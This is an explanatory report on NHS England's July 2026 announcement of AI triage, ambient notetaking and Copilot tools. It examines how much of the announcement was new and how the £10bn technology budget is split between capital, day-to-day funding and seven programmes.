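# The NHS's July 2026 AI rollout and the £10bn technology programme behind it

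## How is the NHS in England organised, and what had it planned before July 2026?

The National Health Service (NHS) in England is tax-funded and provides health care free at the point of use. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own services. On 4 July 2026 NHS England, which is in charge of the English service, announced a faster rollout of artificial intelligence (AI) tools as part of a £10bn technology programme. According to Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026), the tools include a function in the NHS's phone app that directs patients to the right service, software that writes up consultations, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant for more than 500,000 staff. NHS England expects the programme to meet at least half of the commitments in the 10 Year Health Plan, which the government published a year earlier.

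### Who runs what

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) heads the NHS in England. Its minister, the health secretary, has overall financial control of the NHS and oversees its performance, according to the UK government's *Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The department gives most of its money directly to NHS England, which sets the service's priorities, passes funds on and runs national systems such as the NHS App. In 2022-23, the department gave £153bn of its £169bn to NHS England, which passed £107.8bn to integrated care boards, according to The Guardian's *NHS England had handled more than £150bn of spending per year* (2025).

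Integrated care boards are regional bodies that buy care for the people in their area but run no hospitals. On 1 April 2026, twelve boards closed and six new ones opened, according to NHS England's *Integrated care in your area*. These changes are part of a drive to cut running costs and concentrate on "strategic commissioning", which roughly means deciding what care an area needs and paying for it.

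Trusts and general practices provide most NHS care. A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals, mental health, community or ambulance services. A general practice is a surgery run by a group of family doctors (GPs), where most patients go first. It is usually an independent business working under an NHS contract. Practices also work together in 1,250 primary care networks, each serving 30,000 to 50,000 people, according to NHS England's *Structure of the NHS*. Thousands of separate organisations therefore have to act on a national software announcement before it reaches patients.

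On 13 March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and merge its work into the department by March 2027 if Parliament agreed, a timetable that DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026) repeats. The Health Bill would carry out the merger and, as the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026) explains, give ministers new powers to direct trusts and boards. The bill was still in Parliament in November 2026, and the current text in UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) is a House of Lords version from 9 September.

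The health secretary changed twice in 2026. Wes Streeting, who had held the post since 2024 and launched the 10 Year Health Plan, resigned on 14 May. James Murray, until then a Treasury minister, took over the same day, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *James Murray appointed as health secretary*. Murray welcomed the July announcement as health secretary and held the post for only 16 more days. Andy Burnham became prime minister and appointed Yvette Cooper to replace Murray on 20 July, as the Association of Optometrists reported in *Yvette Cooper MP appointed health secretary by Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Sir Jim Mackey was chief executive of NHS England at the time of the announcement.

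### Who buys the technology

Several bodies buy technology for the NHS in England. NHS England pays for shared services, especially the NHS App. Trusts choose and buy their own record systems and most of their other software. Integrated care boards fund much of the IT in GP practices, and practices pick many of their own tools.

Under a framework, which is halfway between national and local buying, a national body vets suppliers and settles the terms, and local organisations then place their own orders. In the 10 Year Health Plan, the government promised a framework for AI notetaking, along with some fully central purchases. One is a "HealthStore" of apps, which the NHS would buy once from a national budget after an evaluation by NICE, the body that judges which treatments the NHS should pay for. The government also proposed an "innovator passport", which would let NHS organisations adopt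 a product that another had already assessed thoroughly, without repeating the assessment. *The 10 Year Plan*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, welcomed the clearer routes but pointed out that the government had yet to publish its chapter on implementation.

The mix of national and local responsibilities can slow things down. In February 2026 NHS England published a registry of companies that sell AI notetaking tools, to help local organisations choose. NHS England says the registry is self-certified, so local buyers still have to check the companies' claims. One local digital team had spent the previous summer considering whether to set up its own framework or wait for the national one, and then waited six to nine months for the registry, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS digital ambition needs reality check amid frontline work pressures*. This is a single anecdote, but the team's hesitation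 was reasonable, because a trust that buys early may find a few months later that the national deal is cheaper or excludes its chosen supplier.

### The hospital waiting list

When a GP refers a patient to a hospital specialist for something that isn't urgent, the NHS starts counting how long the patient waits. Under the NHS Constitution, more than 92% of patients on the list should have been waiting no longer than 18 weeks. NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* tracks this standard every month. The NHS has not met the standard for about ten years.

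At the end of August 2026, the waiting list held 7.37 million cases, according to the BMA's *NHS backlog data analysis*, which the doctors' union compiles from the official monthly figures. These cases involved about 6.24 million people, because some patients are waiting for more than one treatment, as the health think tank The King's Fund explains. Some 2.56 million cases, a little over a third, had been waiting more than 18 weeks, and about 113,000 had been waiting more than a year. The median wait was 12.2 weeks, up from 8 in August 2019.

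The waiting list is shorter than at its 2023 peak but still much longer than before the pandemic. According to The Independent, it stood at 4.57 million in February 2020 and peaked at 7.77 million in September 2023. NHS England had set an interim target of 65% of waits within 18 weeks by March 2026 and narrowly met it, recording 65.3% that month, up 5.5 percentage points on a year earlier (NHS England, 2026). Progress then largely stopped. The share reached 65.8% in June and fell to 65.4% in July, while the list grew from 7.1 million cases in March to 7.33 million. In Healthcare Management's *NHS waiting list rises for third time in four months*, Tim Gardner of the Health Foundation, another think tank, acknowledged that lists often rise at that time of year but called the lack of sustained progress concerning.

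The next targets are 70% by March 2027 and the full 92% by March 2029. *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a Health Foundation projection that, if recent trends continue, the NHS will be treating 92% of patients within 35 weeks by 2029, almost double the promised wait. The foundation points to rising referrals, mostly from GPs. NHS England (2026) counted 3.3% more new waits per working day in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, so hospitals have to treat more people each year to keep the list from growing.

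### The 8am rush

The other pressure falls on GP practices. Many release their same-day appointments when the phone lines open at 8am, so patients all ring at once. Those who get through late may find no appointments left and have to try again the next day. Appointments go to whoever gets through first, regardless of need, so a patient with a minor complaint can get one before someone who is sicker.

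In DHSC's *What the 10 Year Health Plan means for you* (2025), ministers promised to end this "8am scramble" with more GPs, longer opening hours and a guaranteed online appointment within 24 hours. Technology was therefore only part of the plan.

The argument for technology is that many callers don't need a GP. Clow and Hope write in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, a spring 2026 post on an NHS blog, that 40% of the people who go to a GP or to accident and emergency (A&E) could be served just as well somewhere else, such as a pharmacy. They give no source for the figure, which matters because software that sorts patients creates no new appointments. It can put urgent cases first, but it frees up appointments only to the extent that some patients can go elsewhere.

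A patient who reaches a GP sooner may get a hospital referral sooner, so shorter phone waits could lengthen the hospital waiting list.

### The NHS App and the electronic patient record

The NHS App is the national phone app that patients in England use to book appointments, order repeat prescriptions, read NHS messages and see parts of their medical record. According to Clow and Hope, three in four people in England have the app and 27% of the population use it in a given month, so only a little over a third of those who have it use it in a typical month. That seems natural for a health app, since most people are well most of the time, but it means that the number of people who have the app is a poor guide to how many would turn to it first when they fall ill.

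Some evidence suggests that the existing features help. Clow and Hope report that the rate of missed appointments is 25% lower at some trusts with every feature switched on. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the app, because a trust that has managed to switch on every feature is probably better organised in other ways too. The figure also covers only some of these trusts, so it doesn't show what happened at the rest.

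An electronic patient record (EPR) is the system in which a trust keeps its patients' notes, test results, prescriptions and orders for scans or blood tests. Doctors and nurses work in it all day, and any tool that drafts clinical notes has to get them into it. In late 2023 NHS England put the share of trusts with an EPR at about 90%, but each trust has its own. Systems from different suppliers often exchange information badly, and GP practices use different systems again. A hospital doctor may be unable to see what another hospital did last month, so the patient has to repeat their history. The NHS App has a similar problem. BBC's *Patients to get full access to record on NHS App*, published when the government was preparing its plan, reported that GPs and hospitals hold their records locally and that some parts of the health service don't connect to the app.

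### The 10 Year Health Plan

The government published the plan, *Fit for the Future* (DHSC, 2025), on 3 July 2025. In his foreword, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, described three shifts: from hospital to community, from sickness to prevention, and from analogue to digital. Under the digital shift, he wrote, technology would relieve staff of paperwork and make managing one's care as easy as banking or shopping online. The plan also aims to replace two-thirds of outpatient appointments, a target that depends heavily on technology.

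Streeting said the digital shift would make the NHS App a "doctor in your pocket". In a UK government press release, he argued on grounds of fairness that the NHS should offer everyone the instant advice and remote consultations already available to people who can pay for private care. Digital Health's *What does the 10 year health plan mean for digital?* gives the details. By 2028 the app was to be "a full front door to the entire NHS". A tool called My NHS GP would give advice at any hour to people who need non-urgent care. The patient would describe a worry or a symptom, answer follow-up questions chosen by an AI algorithm, and receive personal guidance. My NHS GP was an earlier name for the AI triage tool in the July 2026 announcement. Other promised tools would draw on data from smartwatches, or replace the paper "red book" in which parents keep a child's health record.

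About ten months later, Clow and Hope described a more modest app. It is "not a doctor or nurse", they wrote, and it is not there to treat symptoms. They illustrated this with an early prototype and an invented patient, Alex, who is 39, has type 2 diabetes, gave up smoking six months ago and has had a cough for four weeks. Alex answers questions in the app, which already holds basic facts about him, gets a referral for diagnostic tests and books the appointment within minutes, without calling the surgery. They said that the NHS's AI-assisted triage would include review by a clinician. The app in their example offers a faster route to a consultation or a test, rather than replacing the consultation as "a doctor in your pocket" suggests.

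The government was confident about AI notetaking. The tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. Some GP practices were already using them, and ministers concluded that the problem was "not one of adoption but of scale". They promised the national framework for 2026 and 2027, and help for trusts and practices to adopt the tools safely. Their evidence came from local trials in which the tools saved one to two minutes per GP appointment, according to Pulse's *Government to support AI tools rollout in GP practices*. That is a worthwhile saving on an appointment that typically lasts about ten minutes, but local trials vary widely in quality.

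The government's planned Single Patient Record would bring together what different NHS organisations hold about a patient, for both clinicians and the patient to see. The government planned to start with maternity care because mothers had told it that staff often ignored their preferences. Patients would be able to view the record in the NHS App from 2028 if Parliament found time for the necessary law, which is now part of the Health Bill. DHSC's *Health Bill summary fact sheet* says the department intends to give clinicians in some specialties access as early as mid-2027, and all patients access from 2028. *Digitising the NHS*, a separate UK government timetable, schedules the record's launch in the app for December 2028.

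Before July 2026, NHS England had already directed NHS organisations to deploy notetaking tools "at pace" in its three-year planning framework. On 17 March 2026 the government published a framework for neighbourhood health services, which set out plans to bring AI notetaking to GP practices, expand existing pilots of AI-assisted triage and build online consultations into the NHS App, according to Digital Health's *AVT to be rolled out to GPs under Neighbourhood Health Service*.

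## What was announced on 4 July 2026, and how much of it was new?

NHS England made its announcement on a Saturday, the day before the NHS's 78th anniversary. Its press release, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, opens with the AI triage tool and AI notetaking, then covers seven other items, most in a sentence or less.

NHS England expected the programme to produce £41bn of benefits over a decade. Its other headline claim was about meeting half of the 10 Year Health Plan's commitments. In a footnote to *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026), published on 18 August, NHS England explained that around half of the plan's commitments "refer to technology, digital and data systems". The claim therefore counts all commitments that involve technology equally, whatever their size, and assumes that the programme will deliver every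 one.

Three of the nine items are AI tools:

| AI tool | Who gets it | Where it starts | Date promised | Announced before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI triage in the NHS App | All NHS App users | One Sussex GP practice, then London | More than 200,000 patients by July 2027, all users by April 2028 | Yes, in the 10 Year Health Plan |
| AI notetaking | Clinicians across England | Hospital appointments with no overnight stay | None | Yes, in the 10 Year Health Plan |
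| Microsoft Copilot | 505,000 staff | Trusts, typically with about 2,000 licences each | October 2026 | Yes, in June 2026 |

The other six are services, records and systems:

| Item | Who gets it | Where it starts | Date promised | Announced before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS Online | Patients who choose it when a GP refers them to a specialist | Nine common conditions | 2027 | Yes, in September 2025 |
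| Follow-up requests in the app | Patients who have had treatment | Not stated | None | Yes, in the 10 Year Health Plan |
| Digital rehabilitation | People with common lung and heart conditions | Not stated | None | In part: the plan promised approved health apps |
| Single Patient Record | All patients, and the staff who treat them | Maternity and frailty | Core data from 2028, full record by 2030 | Yes, in the 10 Year Health Plan |
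| Tools for managing urgent and planned care | NHS staff | Not stated | None | Yes, in outline, in the 10 Year Health Plan |
| Cyber security | National and local NHS systems | Not stated | None | A leaked plan listed it in March 2026 |

On 4 July NHS England gave a date for only one of the nine, the triage tool. The other dates come from separate announcements.

### The AI tools and the places that get them first

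After a patient answers its questions, the triage tool directs them to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care advice, or passes the details to clinicians, who decide who needs help first. The first trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England reported shorter phone queues there. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways.

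The next 200,000 or more patients will be in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*. London is very different from rural Sussex, so this stage should show whether the tool works for a different kind of patient, though it will still be untested in most of the country.

NHS England's timetable leaves most of the work until the end. Roughly 40 million people, or three in four people in England, have the app, so the London stage will cover about one in 200 of them. If that stage takes the full 12 months, NHS England will have nine months left to reach everyone else. Switching on the feature nationally is quick, but preparing thousands of GP practices for the requests it generates takes longer.

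The app already had an AI triage tool, though not a national one. Smart Triage, made by the company Rapid Health, has run on GP websites since 2023. Digital Health News' *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reported that more than a million patients, at over 200 practices and primary care networks, could use it to book appointments directly in the app. The next stage of NHS England's own tool will reach about a fifth as many people. NHS planners want 95% of the appointments that follow triage to be available in the app by 2028/29. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* says practices using Smart Triage have met that target three years early, but the accelerator supports Rapid Health and is not a neutral source.

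NHS England named six trusts for the notetaking tools. Four are in south-west London: St George's, Epsom and St Helier, Croydon, and Kingston and Richmond. Tens of thousands of their staff are to get the tools, after a pilot in the emergency department at St George's Hospital in Tooting. The other two, Alder Hey Children's in Liverpool and Manchester University, are expanding their own programmes to more than 3,000 clinicians.

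NHS England did not set a deadline for every trust to have notetaking, or say how many clinicians would use it. It plans to begin with outpatient appointments, where it considers the time savings proven. But most of the figures it gave for notetaking come from emergency departments, where clinicians work quite differently from those in booked clinics.

In Digital Health News' *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*, Rob Thompson, NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer, said that forthcoming guidance would probably treat notetaking built into the electronic patient record as the baseline and discourage separate tools, because staff have trouble getting notes out of them and into the record. This is the most important detail for a trust choosing a supplier, but it was not in the press release. Thompson did not want to dictate which company a trust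 should use. It is still unclear how far trusts must follow the guidance. In Healthcare Management's *AI triage and ambient voice technology among £10bn NHS innovations*, Sir Ciarán Devane of the NHS Alliance, which represents NHS organisations, asked which parts of the programme would be mandatory.

Copilot, the third AI tool, is Microsoft's assistant for office work such as drafting letters and analysing data. NHS England had already announced the deal four weeks earlier, on 7 June (Microsoft, 2026), and the July announcement added nothing new. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* promised access for 505,000 clinicians and support staff by October 2026, after a trial with more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations. NHS England expected ward clerks to use Copilot for rotas and bed management, medical secretaries for patient letters, and managers for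 board papers.

### NHS Online and the Single Patient Record

NHS Online is a hospital trust without a hospital building. Patients referred to a specialist by their GP will be able to choose NHS Online, see a doctor based anywhere in England by video through the NHS App, and go to a site near home for any tests, scans or procedures. Doctors will also be able to review some cases without the patient present, perhaps outside office hours. Starmer announced the service in September 2025. By June 2026 the trust formally existed, with John Browett, a former chief executive of Tesco.com, as its chair, according to NHS England's *Chair of new NHS online hospital trust is named* (2026).

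The service will start with nine common conditions, according to HTN's *First chief executive for NHS Online Trust named as Dame Caroline Clarke*. They include menopause, prostate problems and iron deficiency anaemia. NHS England expects up to 8.5 million virtual appointments and assessments in the first three years, four times the figure for an average trust, according to its *Menopause and prostate conditions prioritised for NHS’s new online hospital* (2026).

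Most of that depends on finding enough doctors. NHS England plans to let staff work for NHS Online alongside their usual jobs, and in its survey of nearly 300 consultants and specialist doctors, 48% were willing to offer at least four hours a week. It concluded that it could run the service without affecting other NHS care. This may be right, but some doctors who said they would work extra hours may not do so, and a consultant who drops a local clinic to see patients online does not increase the total amount of NHS care.

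NHS England first said that patients would use the service from 2027, but Healthcare Management's *Dame Caroline Clarke appointed Online NHS Trust chief executive* now reports that it will deliver care from the end of that year.

Despite its name, the Single Patient Record will connect the separate systems kept by hospitals, GP practices and care providers, not replace them with one new file. *The Single Patient Record* (2026), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes it as a joined-up view that leaves the data where it is. Some areas already have similar "shared care records" that let local clinicians see one another's notes, but these don't extend beyond the region and patients cannot open them.

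DHSC has set three milestones. By March 2027 it wants to join up the existing shared care records so that clinicians have better access to the records of at least 80% of patients. From 2028 patients are due to get access through the app, but only to a core set of data, with extra information for people in maternity care and people living with frailty. Cancer and mental health come later, and the full range of data should be available to everyone by 2030. On 4 July NHS England promised specialists "a full picture" of a patient's history but did not mention the 2030 date, which falls after the three years of funding end.

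Much about the record remains undecided. The Health Bill would let ministers decide later, through regulations, which organisations must share data and who may see it. DHSC plans to limit what staff can see according to their role and to use several suppliers, but it had not chosen any suppliers when it published these plans in May. The bill creates no new legal basis for using the data in planning or research, so anyone who wants it for those purposes will need to rely on an existing one.

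Ministers' forecasts for the single patient record are fairly restrained. The UK government's *20,000 fewer A&E visits a year thanks to single patient record* also predicts 6,000 fewer hospital admissions a year, and savings of more than £20m a year from fewer medication errors, adverse drug reactions and duplicate prescriptions. The predicted fall in A&E visits is about 55 a day across England.

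### Follow-ups, rehabilitation, patient flow and cyber security

Hospitals often book a follow-up appointment after treatment whether or not the patient turns out to need one. Under patient-initiated follow-up, patients ask for an appointment themselves, for example when their symptoms change. In the 10 Year Health Plan, the UK government promised to make this standard by 2026 wherever it is clinically suitable, and to let patients sign up for it through the app over the following years. The July announcement repeated the promise about app sign-up but gave no date.

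The digital rehabilitation tools are meant to help people with common lung and heart conditions manage their exercise and recovery. NHS England described them as "NHS-approved", which suggests they could be offered through HealthStore, a planned app store, but it did not say whether they would be. If they are, patients may have a long wait, because the UK government plans to launch the store in December 2028.

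NHS England was vaguest about the "new digital tools" for managing urgent and planned care. It probably meant two programmes it described in August. One is the continued rollout of the Federated Data Platform, existing software that brings together operational data from separate NHS systems. The other, Establishing Operational Excellence, covers tools for managing the flow of patients through hospitals, up-to-date data for managers, and digital versions of paperwork such as reporting under the Mental Health Act. NHS England intends to use AI here too, so the AI tools are not clearly separate from the rest of the programme.

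The cyber security money will pay for national defences covering NHS England and the wider DHSC group. Trusts could then switch off some of their own security systems and save the cost. NHS England also expects automation to take over some routine threat monitoring.

### What Mackey and Murray promised

Mackey expected the triage tool to get patients to the right service first time, so that those who most need a GP can see one sooner. He said clinicians using notetaking tools could spend "up to a quarter more" of their time with patients, and the whole programme would help cut waiting lists. Murray promised faster access to the right care and relief from "mountains of paperwork", and also said waiting times would fall.

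Neither put a number on the fall in waiting times. The first two claims describe things a trial can measure directly, such as where patients end up or how long a clinician spends typing. Shorter waits depend on what the NHS does with any time it saves and on how many new patients join the list.

Murray also spoke of "the technological innovations I've chosen to prioritise". He had been health secretary for seven weeks, and nearly all of the commitments were older than his appointment, though he may well have chosen among the programmes he inherited.

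### Was the rollout accelerated?

Although the triage tool's rollout was described as accelerated, it is hard to find a new date that is earlier than the old one. The 10 Year Health Plan promised My NHS GP "by 2028", and Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* noted that the plan was already to make the tool available to all users by April 2028. If "by 2028" meant before the year began, April 2028 is a few months later than the 10 Year Health Plan promised.

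By July 2026 patients at least had a specific month by which to expect this feature. In February 2026 Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* had found no exact delivery dates for the app's promised features. NHS England had sent the fact-checking charity a roadmap, last updated in July 2025, that did not mention several of the new tools.

Copilot's deadline was the same in July as in June, when NHS England had already used the word "accelerating" for the same licences. NHS Online and the Single Patient Record also kept their existing dates.

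Notetaking is the part of the announcement most likely to have been sped up. HTN's *10 Year Health Plan notions new operating model, transparency, innovation* (2025) reported that ministers intended to roll out approved AI tools for diagnosis and administration across the NHS from 2027, and the national notetaking rollout is starting a year earlier. But the decision to move faster seems to have come well before July. Digital Health News' *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (2026) describes an unpublished plan, seen in March, that already set aside £200m for the first year of a national rollout and called notetaking a "no regrets" priority. The Treasury had not yet approved that plan, so the July announcement at least turned a draft intention into a public one.

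The money dated from the 2025 spending review, when Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, announced up to £10bn for NHS technology by 2028-29, an increase of almost 50%, according to ITPro's *NHS set for huge tech investment boost in latest spending review*. NHS England acknowledged in the press release that the government had allocated the funding the year before.

The new details in July were mostly local and practical: the expansion from one Sussex practice to more than 200,000 patients, the list of trusts expanding notetaking, and the decision to begin the national notetaking rollout with appointments that need no overnight stay. NHS England also published the £41bn estimate. It presented all this as how it would use the £10bn, but did not say how much money any of the nine items would get.

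## Where does the £10bn come from, and what will it be spent on?

The £10bn figure comes from HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025*, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead in June 2025. In one paragraph, the government promised "up to £10 billion in NHS technology and transformation by 2028-29". The two stated purposes were making the NHS App the "digital front door" to the health service and building the Single Patient Record. The paragraph does not mention AI.

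James Murray told the Commons on 14 July 2026 that the funding was "up to" £10bn, as Westminster Brief recorded, which makes the figure a ceiling. NHS England's press release ten days earlier had left out "up to". The word "transformation" suggests that the money can pay for training and reorganisation as well as software.

The King's Fund describes the £10bn as a total over three years. The health department's whole budget for those years, April 2026 to March 2029, is about £707bn, so technology gets at most 1.4% of it.

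Much of the £10bn is not extra money. The Treasury did not make clear whether the rise of almost 50% on 2025-26 referred to average annual spending or spending in the final year. If it meant the average, the NHS would have spent about £6.7bn over the three years at its 2025-26 rate, so about £3.3bn is new money before adjusting for inflation. If it meant the final year, the amount of new money is smaller.

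The government may also need to spend more than this. An analysis commissioned by the Health Foundation put the cost of digitising health and care at £21bn over five years, according to Digital Health News' *Government to invest up to £10bn* (2025). That is £4.2bn a year, compared with £3.3bn a year from the £10bn, though the comparison is rough because the larger figure includes social care. Health minister Karin Smyth told MPs in April 2026 that councils would get no dedicated funding to update their social care systems, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Services* (2026).

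NHS England got the history of the £10bn wrong in August 2026, when it published its explanation of the £41bn benefits figure. It said the investment had been "confirmed at the Spending Review 2026", but it almost certainly meant the 2025 review. The Treasury now holds a review every two years and had scheduled none for 2026, with the next due in 2027. *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the new chancellor, John Healey, had set the 2026 Autumn Budget for 28 October, so the phrase cannot refer to that either. NHS England also said the £10bn was announced in the 10 Year Health Plan, which came out three weeks after the 2025 review.

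The total could still change, because the Treasury will revisit budgets for 2028-29, the last of the three years, in its 2027 review. The triage tool's national deadline, April 2028, is the first month of that financial year.

### Capital and day-to-day money

Smyth confirmed in December 2025 that the £10bn combines capital and day-to-day funding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2025). The Treasury gives departments a separate budget for each. Capital pays for things that last, such as buildings, computers and some software. Day-to-day funding, also called revenue, pays for wages, running costs and most subscriptions.

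The £10bn consists of over £4.4bn of capital and more than £6bn of day-to-day money, according to DHSC's *10 Year Capital Plan for Health and Social Care* (2026). The government published this split on 8 July 2026, four days after NHS England's announcement.

Those figures add up to more than £10.4bn, which appears to exceed the ceiling, probably because they cover different periods. The Treasury set day-to-day budgets to March 2029 but capital budgets to March 2030. NHS England's *Capital guidance 2026/27 to 2029/30* puts protected capital for technology at around £1bn a year. Without the final year of capital, the total by March 2029 is roughly £9.5bn.

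Rachel Reeves added £300m of technology capital for 2027-28 in the 2025 Autumn Budget, according to The King's Fund, and Smyth described this as building on the £10bn. DHSC's £4.4bn probably includes the £300m, since the department published the larger figure seven months after the Budget, but this is not explicit in the plan.

The split matters for AI because hospitals usually pay for AI software by subscription, using day-to-day money. After Reeves announced the extra £300m, Digital Health News reported concerns on its *Autumn Budget 2025* page that capital funding could delay the AI rollout. A trust can use capital to buy laptops and upgrade its network but still be unable to afford the annual licence for a notetaking tool.

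Day-to-day money is more useful for AI but easier to divert to other costs. Between 2014-15 and 2018-19 the NHS moved £4.3bn out of capital budgets to cover overspending elsewhere, and DHSC says new fiscal rules now prevent this. Those rules don't stop a hard-pressed trust from moving day-to-day technology money to other day-to-day costs. Lord Willis of Knaresborough complained at a hearing on 7 July that trusts often use transformation budgets to relieve spending pressures (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). Pay could add to those pressures, because the Treasury has told departments to fund any pay rise above their plans from savings or higher productivity.

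### The seven programmes

The best available breakdown of the money comes from an unpublished delivery plan that the research company Future Health Intelligence saw in March 2026. Digital Health News reported that DHSC and NHS England intended to spend £7.4bn by 2030 through seven programmes. On 16 July, DHSC told MPs in a written answer how it had allocated the capital for the four years to March 2030 (UK Parliament, *NHS*, 2026).

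| Programme | Total, March 2026 plan | Capital, July 2026 answer | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline productivity | £2.5bn | £801m | AI notetaking, better use of patient record systems, changes to working practices |
| Patient-facing services | Up to £2.5bn | £1,015m | NHS App, triage, booking, screening |
| Transforming and connecting care | £1.1bn | £440m | Single Patient Record, genomic records, links between systems |
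| Core infrastructure | £617m | £337m | Microsoft services, cloud, single sign-on, replacing old systems |
| Cyber improvement | £279m | £36m | National cyber defences |
| One Digital | £148m | £2m | Not stated |
| Operational excellence | £138m | £65m | Data, automation and AI for running hospitals |
| Sum of the seven | £7.28bn | £2.70bn | |

The seven budgets add up to £7.28bn, about £120m short of the reported £7.4bn. Rounding in the three largest figures could just about explain the difference. The capital column comes from a later document, in which the patient-facing programme appears to be called "Transforming the Patient Experience", so shares calculated from it are approximate.

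Two programmes, frontline productivity and patient-facing services, account for about two-thirds of the money. They also include the two main tools in the July announcement. Cyber security gets less than 4%, nearly all of it day-to-day spending.

The plan was provisional in March, and NHS England has changed it since. Its August list still had seven investments, but the Federated Data Platform had replaced One Digital. NHS England was also still waiting for final approval of the business case for core infrastructure, six weeks after announcing how it would use the money.

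Frontline productivity is the programme most trusts will deal with directly. Under the NHS England capital guidance, each region gets an amount based on its population and on how advanced its trusts' technology already is. Regions then draw up multi-year plans with local organisations. Trusts cannot use this money for routine replacement of old computers and software, which they must pay for from their ordinary capital budgets. A trust with ageing equipment may therefore have to spend its own money before it can make good use of the new tools.

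### Why £7.4bn and £10bn differ

The £7.4bn is the smaller sum but covers a longer period, to 2030 rather than March 2029. The most likely explanation is that the £7.4bn pays for new programmes, while the £10bn also pays to keep existing systems running.

The July breakdown of capital supports this. Of the £4,467m total, £1,771m lies outside the seven programmes:

| Capital outside the seven programmes | Amount |
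|---|---|
| Live services | £1,059m |
| Digital diagnostics | £339m |
| Federated Data Platform | £204m |
| Health Data Research Service | £169m |

"Live services" presumably means national systems already in use, which also need day-to-day money. Smyth told MPs in April, according to Parallel Parliament, that NHS England spends about £1bn a year centrally on operating, supporting and upgrading national systems, including the NHS App. Three years of that would be about £3bn, slightly more than the £2.6bn gap. The two sets of figures overlap, so adding them would count some spending twice, but either one accounts for most of the gap.

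The government has not published its own reconciliation, and some of the gap may reflect changes to a draft. In April, for example, Smyth said NHS England would invest about £2bn with care providers through frontline productivity, not £2.5bn. The other £500m may be for national spending within the programme, or the budget may have shrunk.

If running costs are the main explanation, about a quarter of the £10bn falls outside the programmes meant to change the NHS. That spending is necessary to keep services such as the NHS App working, but it is odd to include it in the cost of a "major overhaul".

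The government seems to have announced some of the same money under two headings for the Health Data Research Service, which will give researchers access to NHS data. In the 2025 review, the Treasury announced up to £600m for the service, in a separate paragraph from the £10bn. DHSC now counts £169m for it within its technology capital.

### How much of the money is for AI?

NHS England has not published a total for AI spending. The clearest figure is the £200m that the unpublished plan set aside for the first year of the national notetaking rollout. That is 2% of the £10bn, or 8% of the frontline productivity budget. If NHS England spent as much in each of the three years, notetaking would cost £600m, or 6% of the £10bn. The total could be lower if much of the first year's money goes on setup, or higher as more clinicians start using the tools.

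NHS England has not publicly confirmed the £200m or given a figure for later years. It is also unclear how much would go on licences, staff training and connecting the tools to patient records.

Central funding won't cover everything the NHS spends on notetaking. Rob Thompson, NHS England's technology chief, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that trusts able to introduce the tools themselves, such as Manchester, could do so. NHS England would give the others money, expertise and help changing working practices. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but some of the cost will fall on trusts' own budgets and won't show up in the national figures.

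The triage tool has no published budget for either the London stage or the national rollout. It belongs to the £2.5bn patient-facing programme, in which "access, triage and navigation" is one of five themes. The others include prevention and planned hospital care, so the programme's total is a poor guide to the cost of triage. Copilot probably falls under core infrastructure, which pays for "Microsoft capabilities" and much else.

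AI is also part of programmes with other main purposes. Under operational excellence, NHS England wants to use it to manage patient flow and support clinical decisions, and DHSC says AI is being piloted on the Federated Data Platform to reduce paperwork. Spending on AI would be hard to separate from spending on the rest of these systems. Some AI spending has been announced separately, such as the £20m to extend AI tools for reading chest X-rays.

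AI's share must therefore be higher than the 2% reported for notetaking, but it is probably still small. The largest identifiable costs are for the NHS App and other patient services, patient records, infrastructure and systems already in use. Thompson told the Lords committee that the health service was "in the foothills of using AI". That description fits the budget better than the July press release does, which has an AI rollout in its headline and the £10bn a few lines below.

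### Less for hospitals, and less for buying systems

The March plan also changed who would get the money and what they would spend it on. Jon Hoeksma, chief executive of Future Health Intelligence, told Digital Health News that half of the £2.5bn for frontline productivity, or about £1.25bn, would go to community services such as district nursing and local clinics. Until then, he said, 95% of national investment had gone to acute care, which mostly means general hospitals.

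The aim of splitting spending evenly between hospitals and community services by 2030 follows from the 10 Year Health Plan's shift of care from hospital to community. Nurses who visit patients at home need a way to open the national record there. But the programme's first large project, the notetaking rollout, is starting in hospitals, so NHS England would have to spend heavily on community services later to reach an even split. The published formula divides the money between regions by population and digital maturity, though national rules could still reserve half for community care.

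The second change is to spend half of the investment on changing how people work instead of buying systems. The previous programme, Frontline Digitisation, began in 2021 and provided £2bn to help trusts move from paper to digital records, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). Most trusts now have an electronic record, so buying more would achieve little. The new programme is meant to help staff get more out of the systems they have.

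In practice this means training people, redesigning clinics and getting rid of old processes. If a hospital buys notetaking software but its secretaries still type up the same consultations, it pays for the work twice. NHS England's board acknowledged that the health service has a poor record of turning technology's potential into results, according to HTN's *NHS England board updates on productivity, league tables reporting, and digital funding*. The board wanted to spend more on implementation and make managers responsible for the gains. It also suggested changing how NHS England pays and oversees trusts to give them a direct incentive to use the technology.

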